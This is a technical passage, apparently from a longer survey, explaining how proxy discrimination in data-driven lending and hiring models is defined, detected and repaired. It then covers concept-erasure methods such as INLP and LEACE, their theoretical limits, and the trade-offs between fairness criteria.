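Each variable must therefore determine the other. Their values need not match, so a variable that is 0 whenever Z is 1, and 1 whenever Z is 0, is still a perfect proxy.

### Four banks

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* illustrates the definition with four ways a bank might offer loans. To put numbers on them, suppose there are four equally common zip codes, w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂. Everyone in w₁ and w₂ is white, and everyone in b₁ and b₂ is Black. Half of each group is highly interested in taking out a loan, and the bank knows who they are.

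| Version | Offers loans to | Offer rate, white | Offer rate, Black | Proxy use of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | applicants recorded as white | 100% | 0% | yes |
| Inferred use | w₁ and w₂ | 100% | 0% | yes |
| No use | w₁ and b₁ | 50% | 50% | no |
| Masked use | high interest in w₁ and w₂, low interest in b₁ and b₂ | 50% | 50% | yes |

An auditor who changes the race field and watches the decision would catch only the first bank. Comparing offer rates would also catch the second, but would not distinguish the third from the fourth. The third bank might prefer two suburbs that happen to have the same racial mix as the city. The fourth makes offers to Black applicants only where they are unlikely to accept.

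Inspecting the programs distinguishes the third bank from the fourth. The fourth bank tests whether the zip code is w₁ or w₂. The result identifies race exactly, and changing it reverses every decision. The third bank tests whether the zip code is w₁ or b₁, and the result is independent of race. An auditor could also expose the fourth bank by comparing offer rates by race among high-interest applicants alone, where they are 100% and 0%, but would first have to know to divide applicants by interest.

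The masked bank in the paper has a slightly different rule, offering loans to white applicants and to anyone with low interest. Read literally, this rule would still favour white applicants, since on these numbers 100% of them would get offers, compared with 50% of other applicants. The association disappears completely only if the bank also turns away white applicants with low interest, as in the table.

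### Why prediction must run both ways

The third bank also shows why Datta and colleagues require each variable to predict the other. Its program uses the zip code, which determines race and influences the decision. If predicting race were enough to make something a proxy, this bank would have proxy use even though it treats the two groups identically. But each group lives in two zip codes, so race does not determine the zip code, and the zip code is not a perfect proxy.

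The same problem would arise in almost any learned model, because enough inputs together can predict nearly any protected attribute. A one-way rule would therefore prohibit most models. The two-way rule identifies the part of an input that carries Z. If only the last digit of a zip code revealed race, a program that used that digit would have proxy use, and a program that used only the other digits would not.

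Tschantz finds this counterintuitive in some cases, because a proxy is meant to predict the protected attribute, not the reverse. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals the user's sex, but it can't be determined from the user's sex, so it is not a proxy under the two-way rule. Datta's group told him they would describe the locker number as something from which a program can compute a proxy, the locker room.

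### Degrees of association and influence

Real proxies are rarely perfect, and a step that matters for one improbable applicant is hardly worth an auditor's time. Datta and colleagues therefore also give a graded version. They measure association by normalised mutual information,

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where H(X, Z) is the entropy of the pair. This is the same as I(X; Z) / H(X, Z). It is 0 when the variables are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The lender's postcode has 0.53 bits of information about the group, and the pair has an entropy of 1.47 bits, so the association is 0.36.

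To measure influence, they draw two people at random, x and x′, replace the first person's intermediate result with the second's, and see whether the first person's output changes:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))].

For the lender that approves only North, two random applicants live in different postcodes half the time, and the swap then always reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5. A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence above δ. The basic version corresponds to ε = 1 and δ = 0.

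Grading the association weakens the protection for harmless programs. At the third bank, the whole zip code has an association with race of 0.5 and an influence of 0.5. Its association is higher than that of the lender's postcode, even though this bank makes the same share of offers to each group. With 1,024 equally common zip codes instead of four, half of them white and half Black, the association would fall to 0.1. So the association depends partly on how finely the data divide people.

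### Four axioms that conflict

Datta and colleagues wanted to justify their definition by deriving it from properties that any reasonable definition should have. They began with four, all stated in terms of the model's input–output function:

- *Explicit use.* If Z is an influential input, the model has proxy use of Z.
- *Preprocessing.* If a model has proxy use of Z, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always recovers that input from the others.
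- *Dummy.* Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- *Independence.* If the inputs, taken together, are independent of Z, the model does not have proxy use of Z.

They then used the parity example to prove that no definition satisfies all four. Let X and Z be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y = X ⊕ Z, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

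1. Take a model that receives Y and Z and returns Y ⊕ Z. Changing Z changes the output, so by the explicit use axiom the model has proxy use of Z.
2. Give the model X as an extra input that it ignores. By the dummy axiom, it still has proxy use.
3. Replace Y with X ⊕ Z, which always equals it. By the preprocessing axiom, the model still has proxy use. It now computes (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z, which is just X.
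4. As a function, this model no longer depends on Z, so remove Z from the inputs. By the dummy axiom, a model that receives X and returns X has proxy use of Z.
5. But X is independent of Z, so by the independence axiom this model does not have proxy use of Z, which is a contradiction.

In the proof, Y can be thought of as a scrambled copy of X, and Z as the key. The first model uses the key to unscramble the copy. When the scrambling also happens inside the model, the key cancels out and the input–output function no longer depends on it.

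Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the axioms to the text of the program. The program (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z mentions Z twice, and replacing only one of the two mentions changes the output, so the program has proxy use. Step 4 fails because the text uses Z. A program that simply returns X does not have proxy use. They show that text-based versions of the explicit use and preprocessing axioms lead exactly to their basic definition.

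### Same outputs, different answers

Two programs that give the same output for every possible input can therefore differ in whether they use a proxy, because proxy use depends on how a program computes its output. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot determine whether a program uses a proxy, however many cases they test.

The definition also finds proxy use in the lender's small network, even though the postcode has no effect on its score. The network adds r + p to r − p, so the postcode p cancels out and leaves 2r, twice the repayment score. If an analyst replaces only the first p with another applicant's, the network's score changes half the time. The postcode step has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 0.5, the same figures as for the lender that approves only North. Rewriting the program as 2r would remove the proxy use without changing anyone's score.

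The opposite error is also possible. Lohaus and colleagues reconstructed a network trained for equal outcomes. Their reconstruction clearly uses a proxy, because it estimates each person's group in a separate step that influences its decisions. The original network made nearly the same decisions, but its code had no such step.

Datta and colleagues slightly reduce the dependence on how a program is written. Their software treats x₁ + x₂ + x₃ as the same program however the terms are grouped, so it would find a proxy made of x₁ and x₃. But they assume that the company cooperates with the audit, and they do not claim that their method works against a developer who rewrites a program to hide a proxy.

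### Detection and repair

The detection algorithm checks every expression in the program, such as a condition in a decision tree or a group of terms in a sum. Using a dataset that records Z, it calculates each expression's association with Z and influence on the output, and reports the expression if both reach the chosen thresholds. When an expression occurs several times, the algorithm tries every subset of the occurrences. Datta and colleagues prove that this search finds every case that fits their definition, although the number of expressions in a logistic regression grows exponentially with its size.

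A person then decides which cases are acceptable. In one test, a model that predicted whether students would struggle at school used short study time, which was a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers judged this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for advertising contraception in Indonesia that used education as a proxy for religion.

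For each unacceptable case, the repair algorithm replaces an expression in or near the proxy with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least among those that bring the association or the influence down to the threshold. Every replacement shortens the program, so the process eventually stops.

In their main experiment, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records to predict who had a high income. They withheld marital status, but the tree used a column called "relationship", which was a more detailed version of the same thing. They deleted that column too and trained a new tree. Its predictions had little association with marital status, but one part of it combined three other features:

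age ≤ 31, sex = 0 and capital loss ≤ 1,882.50.

This combination had an association of 0.1 with marital status and an influence of 0.1, which the researchers considered relatively strong. Deleting all three columns could have made the predictions worse. The repair algorithm instead removed every expression above the chosen thresholds and left most of the tree unchanged.

Repair does not always remove the proxy. When *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* repeated the exercise with gender as the withheld variable, the tree split first on relationship status, which has "husband" and "wife" among its values. The repaired tree kept this split. The algorithm had replaced a later condition, about education, with a constant, which reduced the effect of relationship status on the tree's output.

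To measure how much repair changes a model's predictions, Datta and colleagues planted a perfect proxy for alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted students' grades. The search found the proxy every time. The share of predictions that stayed the same after repair fell linearly as the proxy's influence increased, so removing a weak proxy changed few predictions.

The companion paper also found a possible case of masking in a real dispute. The city of New Haven had refused to promote any firefighters after an exam because too few minority candidates had qualified, and some of the other candidates sued. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, lower than that of its separate branches for lieutenants (0.051) and captains (0.060). These differences are small and the data cover only 118 people, so they illustrate masking but are weak evidence about the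 exam.

### Weak proxies and deep networks

The software examines one expression at a time, and its creators acknowledge that this can miss a proxy spread across a model. Many expressions may each have too little influence to reach the threshold but have a lot together. A linear model is a partial exception, because any group of terms in its sum counts as an expression. The search could therefore find a proxy made of 25 weak features, like those in the earlier calculation, but 25 terms form more than 33 million groups. If a decision tree tested the same features in separate branches, the search could miss the proxy.

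Proxy use is even harder to find in deep neural networks. Datta and colleagues could write a network out in the simple programming language they use, but the program would be far too long to search. They expected networks to need new methods for grouping many small calculations into meaningful steps. The program also wouldn't provide a natural list of steps to check, because information about Z can lie along any direction in a representation.

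Researchers who study networks often work in the opposite order. They choose Z first, then find the directions that predict it and remove them, as Kim and colleagues did with chest X-rays. This kind of test covers only the directions that its probe can find.

### Proxies in a causal graph

Another definition starts outside the model. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. As Tschantz describes their approach, a proxy is a variable downstream of the protected attribute that the analyst chooses to label as one. A model discriminates by proxy if, for some output y and some pair of values p and p′,

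Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′)).

Here Ŷ is the model's output, and do(P = p) means setting the proxy P to the value p, which also changes anything that depends on P. Datta and colleagues' test of influence instead holds the other inputs fixed.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a lender takes 10 points off the score of anyone in South, but people who live there receive a local subsidy, and the extra income adds 10 points. Editing only the postcode changes the score, so the postcode is influential. Moving an applicant to South doesn't change the score, because the two effects cancel, so Kilbertus and colleagues would not count the model as discriminating by proxy. Suppose another lender ignores the postcode but uses the distance to its nearest branch. The postcode is not influential, but moving an applicant changes the distance and so the score. Datta and colleagues'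 search could still report the distance itself if it was associated with the group.

Unlike Datta and colleagues' method, the causal approach needs a causal graph that people can agree on. It also excludes some familiar proxies. Tschantz mentions that Walmart used willingness to gather shopping carts as a sign that a worker would not have high healthcare costs. Both result from good health and neither causes the other, so willingness to gather carts would not count as a proxy under the causal approach.

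### The reason a feature is useful

A variable can be associated with a protected attribute and influence a model's output in a way that few people would call proxy discrimination. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test. The test result is associated with race and influences the prediction, but it is useful because it detects the cause of the disease.

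Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, a feature is a proxy when it predicts the outcome because of its association with the protected trait. The lender's postcode fits completely, since it does not help predict approval once the group is known. The genetic test is not a proxy in this sense, because it still predicts the disease among people of the same race.

An auditor can check this by adding the protected attribute back to the inputs and retraining the model. With the lender's data, the coefficient on the postcode falls from 0.24 to 0. Tschantz warns that the result can depend on the training method. If two inputs are identical, ridge regression, a form of linear regression that favours small coefficients, gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are included and a weight of 1 when only one is. Each input would then appear to be a proxy for the other.

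Tschantz endorses none of the definitions he surveys. He argues that a precise definition will either cover only an artificially narrow set of cases or prohibit almost all classification, because nearly every useful feature is at least a weak proxy for something. He would keep the term as a name for a group of related concerns, which become more serious as more of them apply to the same model.

### When a proxy should count as the real thing

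Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests three kinds of definition on two cases. In the first, a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, a bank's algorithm does not take race as an input but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and as a result the bank turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers.

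| What makes a feature a proxy | Facebook group | Zip code |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected trait | yes | no |
| Past discrimination explains the correlation | no | yes |
| Someone chose it in order to select people by the protected trait | no | no |

Zip codes fail the first definition because they also reflect wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. The third definition comes from American constitutional law. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men. It held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women.

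Hellman argues that we can't choose between these definitions by asking what the word "proxy" means, because people use it in all three ways. She thinks the more important question is when using a feature should count, legally or morally, as using the protected trait. When it should, the decision-maker needs a strong justification but may have one, so using a proxy in this sense is not always wrong.

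The answer depends partly on what discrimination is. Hellman describes an employer who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring, but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified because of his race. This is racial discrimination if discrimination depends on what caused the decision, but not if it depends on the employer's own reasons. If it depends on reasons, a machine-learning system almost never discriminates by proxy, since it has no reasons of its own and somebody would have to instruct it to use a proxy. All three kinds of definition remain possible if discrimination depends on causes.

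It also depends on why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman thinks treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, unlike treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. She also holds the causal view of discrimination, so she accepts that an algorithm can use a proxy without anyone intending it. She acknowledges that both positions are open to dispute.

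Datta and colleagues leave these judgements to the person who reviews their algorithm's results. But the reviewer sees only features that have a current statistical association with Z. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose account Hellman discusses, argues that past discrimination can make a feature a proxy even if no such association exists today. If she is right, the algorithm would discard some proxies before anyone could judge them.

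## Erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure means altering a model's representation so that nobody can predict the withheld variable Z from it. It is a natural next step when deleting an input has failed, because the representation combines information from all the proxies. If the lender's network infers an applicant's group from a mixture of postcode, income and surname, the designer does not need to find out which of them it used. An *eraser* is a function r that replaces each vector x with an altered vector r(x). The designer can use data on past applicants whose groups are on record to learn what r should remove.

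A representation is *guarded* against a class of predictors if none of them can predict Z from it better than a guess that is the same for everyone. Researchers know exactly how to guard a representation against linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of its entries, but guarding it against every predictor is much harder.

### Gender in word vectors

The first methods for erasing a concept worked on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They removed that component from the vectors of words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained new vectors that concentrated gender information in one entry, which a user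 could delete. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the information remained. They ran two tests on the words with the strongest gender associations in the original vectors. In the first, a clustering algorithm given no gender labels divided 1,000 words into two groups. In the second, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words classified 4,000 others.

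| Method | Clusters match gender, before | after | Classifier accuracy, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the gender direction (2016) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Confine gender to one entry (2018) | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words. Afterwards, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could use clusters like this to learn to prefer men, without using any explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it, so methods that target the direction mostly hide the bias.

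### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a paper that Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, let the data choose the directions. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* or INLP, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the vectors. For two groups, its weights form a single vector w.
2. Remove each vector's component along w, which gives x − (w·x / w·w)w. The classifier now gives the same score to everyone.
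3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Erasure takes repeated rounds because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 words from each of three groups: male-biased, female-biased and neutral. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this because the method is designed only to stop linear classifiers.

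Each round of projection also risks removing useful information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection, based on the difference between the group averages, guarded against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

### The equal-means theorem

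Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. They proved that no linear predictor beats a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. For two groups, the condition is

E[X | Z = 0] = E[X | Z = 1].

"Beats" here means has a lower expected loss, for any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training are both convex.

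One half of the proof starts with any linear predictor b + w·x. Because the loss is convex, its average within a group is at least the loss from giving every member the predictor's score for the group's average vector. If the groups share the same average vector, that score is the same for everyone, so a constant guess can do at least as well as the predictor.

The other half of the proof starts from a constant guess that no linear predictor can improve on. Under cross-entropy loss, moving the weights slightly away from zero then cannot change the loss to first order. Belrose and colleagues show that this requires the group averages to be equal.

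Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between Z and every entry of the vector, so an eraser only has to remove the covariance. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

W rescales the data so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated. P picks out the directions that covary with Z, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes only one direction. It makes the smallest change to the vectors, in mean squared distance, of any linear map, with or without an added constant, that equalises the group averages.

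This works perfectly for the lender's small network. Its representation has the entries a = r + p and b = r − p, where r is again the repayment score and p is the postcode. If repayment scores have the same average in both groups, the group averages differ only along a − b. LEACE then turns both entries into r plus a constant, which removes the postcode completely. The network's score depends only on a + b, so the ranking of applicants stays the same.

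Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. After erasure, linear classifiers predicted the person's gender no better than guessing. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession dropped from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained this classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. Linear erasure of gender therefore did not prevent a linear classifier from treating men and women differently within professions.

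### What equal averages leave behind

The coin-toss example from earlier shows that the theorem's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear predictors. Let the representation consist of two fair coin tosses, U and V, with Z equal to 1 if they differ. The pair is (0, 1) or (1, 0) when Z is 1, and (0, 0) or (1, 1) when Z is 0, so the average is (½, ½) in both cases. Because the averages are equal, LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged, and a nonlinear probe can still recover Z every time by checking whether the two entries differ.

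Even a linear rule can partly predict Z here, because the theorem concerns convex losses and accuracy is not a convex loss. A straight line can separate (1, 1) from the other three pairs, and guessing that Z is 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for the rest is right 75% of the time. Training with cross-entropy would not find this rule, since it would converge to a constant score, but someone could write it by hand.

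He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE estimates the averages from a sample, so it guarantees that they are equal only on that sample. On new data, they may differ slightly. A linear probe that scores 0.5 on the original sample therefore tests nothing, because any other result was mathematically impossible.

Group membership can also be unpredictable across a whole population but still predictable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender might be hidden across all professions but predictable among nurses, so in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single profession. In tests of LEACE on four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs, He and colleagues found the problem in all four. They also studied chest X-rays that a hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. After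 erasure, an attacker could still detect which patients had a chest tube by comparing patients with the same diagnosis.

Their work also explains why an ordinary audit can miss this. Anyone who knows the task label can use it to guess Z without seeing the representation. For the lender, past approval alone separates the groups with an AUC of 0.5 + 0.30/2 = 0.65. An auditor might conclude that a probe with an AUC of 0.60 on the erased vectors has learned nothing beyond what the label provides, but the probe could be extracting extra information within each label while ranking applicants badly across labels.

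### Erasers for nonlinear probes

Several newer methods try to stop nonlinear predictors as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Their eraser, LEOPARD, searches for a projection onto fewer dimensions that makes the groups' vectors indistinguishable. It measures how far apart two groups are by

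average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B,

where the similarity of two vectors x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) and σ sets the scale. With full knowledge of the distributions, this measure is zero exactly when they coincide, and no predictor of any kind could then recover Z. In the coin example, the projection that keeps U and drops V achieves this.

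Training only reduces an estimate of the measure, computed from a finite sample. The method also assumes that all the information about Z lies in a set of directions that a projection can remove. Saillenfest and Lemberger report the best results at the time on several standard collections of word vectors, biographies and tweets. These results are evidence that the method works against the probes they tried, but they don't prove that nobody can recover the attribute. Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that applies LEACE first, because matching distributions approximately can leave a difference in the averages that a linear classifier could use.

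Obliviator, another eraser from 2025, works in a larger space of nonlinear features. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) describe it in *MANCE* as computing many such features from the representation and repeatedly removing the directions that best predict Z. This can help in the coin example, where the product U × V averages 0 when Z is 1 and ½ when Z is 0. A method that includes this product as a feature can detect a difference that neither coin shows on its own. The features are only an approximation, however, and the support for the method is its performance against nonlinear probes. Avitan and colleagues also note that the erased vector may have a different number of entries from the original, so a researcher can probe it but may be unable to put it back into the model.

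Avitan and colleagues' own method, MANCE, trains a neural network to predict Z and then moves each vector in a direction that weakens the prediction. Natural representations seem to occupy only part of the space of possible vectors, so MANCE estimates the local shape of that part from each vector's nearest neighbours and allows only small moves along it to avoid damaging other information. It trains a new network after every eight rounds because removing the easiest clues can expose others.

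The researchers tested MANCE in 119 settings: 13 language models with three concepts each, and 40 attributes of celebrity photographs under two limits on damage to other information. The strongest version first equalises the group averages with LEACE, then removes the largest differences in how the entries vary together. It outperformed Obliviator at the same limits on damage. The evidence is again empirical, so if a new network fails to predict Z, that rules out one more way of reading it, but a different kind of probe may still succeed.

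Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove a theorem about nonlinear erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They jointly train an encoder that turns the original vector X into an erased vector R and a decoder that reconstructs X from R and the true value of Z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and statistical dependence between R and Z. Since the decoder receives Z separately, R only needs to contain the rest of the information in X.

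The theorem states that if the decoder rebuilds X exactly and R is independent of Z, then

I(X;R) = H(X | Z),

and no other representation that is computed from X and independent of Z retains more information about X. The reasoning is short. Because R is independent of Z and X determines Z, all the information R has about X is information beyond Z, so I(X;R) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z). Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero.

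Independence is one of the theorem's premises, so the theorem cannot show that a particular trained encoder has achieved it. It shows only that an encoder which meets both premises loses no more information than necessary. The theorem also assumes that Z and some unobserved factor U together determine X, that different pairs of Z and U never produce the same X, and that U is independent of Z. The last assumption fails if, for example, income is among the things to preserve and differs between the groups. In a simulation, small violations caused only small losses.

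Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal conditions. To check the networks they trained, they rely on statistical tests of dependence and nonlinear probes on new data, as other researchers do. They report a better balance between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods, including a version of Obliviator with access to the task labels. One result concerns gender and profession in the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used.

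### Later layers can compute Z again

An eraser that works at one layer may not stop the model from using Z, because later layers can recompute it. In the coin example, linear guarding holds perfectly for the pair (U, V), but the next layer of an ordinary network can easily compute |U − V|, which equals Z. A linear probe at that layer would then recover Z every time.

Elazar and colleagues observed this in BERT (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). They used INLP to remove linear information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and then trained probes on every later layer. When they erased this information at any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Erasing it in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild it.

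The result was different when the word itself was hidden and BERT had to predict it from context. Erasing part-of-speech information at the second layer then left probes on later layers with an accuracy of only 33% to 42%. A likely explanation is that when a word is visible, later layers can recover its part of speech from its identity. Elazar and colleagues caution that the reasons need more research.

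LEACE's exact linear guarantee does not prevent erased information from being recovered at a later layer either. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes applying LEACE to the first block's output at every input position to erase information about how spread out an object appears. The rest of the network was left unchanged. After the next attention step, which combines information from different positions, a linear probe could predict 90.9% of the variation in this quantity, compared with 91.2% without erasure.

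When an eraser changes only some positions in the input, later layers can copy the information from the others. If the network has a connection that skips the edited layer, they can also get the information through it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a related problem in image classifiers. An image cue may have changed other parts of the computation before the erasure, so it can still affect the decision even when a linear probe at the edited layer finds almost nothing.

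A direct response is to erase the concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call *concept scrubbing*. Fitting all the erasers to the original network is unreliable because each eraser changes the vectors that later layers receive. Their procedure therefore works from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser to the vectors as altered by the earlier ones.

Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser raised the error to 3.24, apparently because it damaged more of the other information. Scrubbing removes only the information that a linear predictor could recover at each layer. Belrose and colleagues do not know whether a network trained with scrubbing applied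 would learn to encode the information in a nonlinear form instead.

### How much information has to go

Complete removal is always possible in a trivial sense, since an eraser can replace every vector with the same constant. The real question is how much useful information can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit. If an erased representation R is computed from X alone and is independent of Z, then

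I(R;X) ≤ H(X | Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z).

The eraser must therefore remove at least as many bits as the original representation held about Z. In the coin example, X holds two bits and one of them is about Z, so at most one bit can survive, and keeping only U preserves it.

The paper's conditions for perfect erasure assume that X and Z each take finitely many values and that no two groups share a representation. Under those assumptions, perfect erasure is possible if there are more possible representations than values of Z, or if the smallest of a set of measures of correlation between X and Z is zero. These conditions do not ensure that an eraser can reach the upper limit on what survives.

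The lender's postcode meets neither condition, and the two groups share postcodes. If an eraser outputs "yes" with probability s for applicants in North and t for those in South, group A gets "yes" with probability 0.9s + 0.1t and group B with probability 0.1s + 0.9t. These are equal only if s = t, in which case the output no longer depends on the postcode. The upper limit on what could survive is 0.47 bits, but here removing all the information about group leaves no information about postcode.

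An eraser can keep more information when the representation has more possible values. In the city described earlier, group A makes up 95%, 60%, 40% and 5% of four equally large districts. An eraser could output only whether someone lives in one of the two extreme districts or one of the two middle ones. Group A makes up half of each pair, so the output reveals nothing about group membership, but it still keeps one of the original two bits. That bit may be useless for predicting repayment, because the limit applies to information of every kind.

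Removing a concept completely can also delete information that nobody wanted to remove. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which the verb "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. The representation has one direction for grammatical number and another for the verb. Erasing the number direction leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number in the choice of verb, and removing those bits would require erasing the verb too. Guerner and colleagues therefore define successful erasure as if the two directions varied independently, which preserves the verb but deliberately leaves a proxy for number in place.

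### When the task is associated with Z

The conflict is sharper when the model must predict something that differs between groups. Suppose the lender wants to prevent linear predictors from recovering an applicant's group, both in the whole population and separately among approved and refused applicants. The two groups must then have the same average vector within each outcome, m₁ for approved applicants and m₀ for refused ones. The lender approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, so their overall averages are 0.7m₁ + 0.3m₀ and 0.4m₁ + 0.6m₀. These must also be equal, which requires m₁ = m₀. By the equal-means theorem, no linear predictor could then distinguish approved from refused applicants better than a constant guess.

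He and colleagues prove this for any two-valued task associated with a two-valued Z. A designer who still cares about the task has to choose between guarding the whole population and guarding each outcome separately. Their own eraser guards each outcome separately. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the linear accuracy lost with LEACE. Within each diagnosis, the amount of information left about chest tubes was close to the amount LEACE left, within a margin the researchers had set beforehand. The eraser deliberately leaves whatever can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself.

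Erasure can even make a model use a proxy that it did not use before. Suppose repayment scores in the lender's small network now average 0.4 points higher in group A than in group B, and the network's score still does not depend on the postcode. LEACE leaves only one combination of r and p, and its average must be the same in both groups. The postcode entry p averages 0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B, so that combination is r − 0.25p, up to a constant and a change of scale. An applicant in North would then need a repayment score half a point higher than one in South to get the same result. This would also disadvantage the 10% of group B who live in North, much like the short-haired women in Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation.

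Zhao and Gordon proved a bound on the cost in accuracy, which applies to any method that gives two groups the same rate of positive decisions. If e_A and e_B are the error rates in the two groups, and π_A and π_B are the shares of each group with a positive outcome in the data, then

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

For the lender, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. If the lender approves 55% of each group, at least 15% of group A are refused despite a recorded approval, and at least 15% of group B are approved despite a recorded refusal. If it approves 70% of each group, group A's error rate could fall to zero, but group B's would be at least 30%.

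The bound also applies to complete erasure, because any model that uses only a representation with no information about Z must have equal decision rates across values of Z. The bound counts decisions that differ from the recorded outcomes as errors. The lender's recorded outcomes are past approvals, so if those decisions were unfair, some of the counted errors would be corrections of them.

### When removal creates new bias

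Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested what happens when removal succeeds. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of invariance. *Marginal invariance*, which most erasers aim for, requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group and implies equal decision rates. *Class-conditional invariance* requires this only among people with the same outcome and implies equal error rates, or equalized odds.

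When the groups have different outcome rates, marginal invariance normally makes the error rates unequal. Suppose the lender approves 55% of each group as accurately as possible. Its only errors in group A are refusing 21% of the applicants recorded as approved, and its only errors in group B are approving 25% of the applicants recorded as refused.

The researchers used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert. In some experiments, they removed positive cases from one group to increase the difference in outcome rates. Many well-known methods failed to remove the demographic information properly, so the tabular experiments used a method that could closely align the groups' distributions. The table below gives the results on three of the datasets. A probe score of 0.5 means the probe could only guess the group.

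| Data | Training | AUC for the task | Probe score for the group | Gap in decision rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
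| Crime in US communities | ordinary | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| | marginal | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| | class-conditional | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

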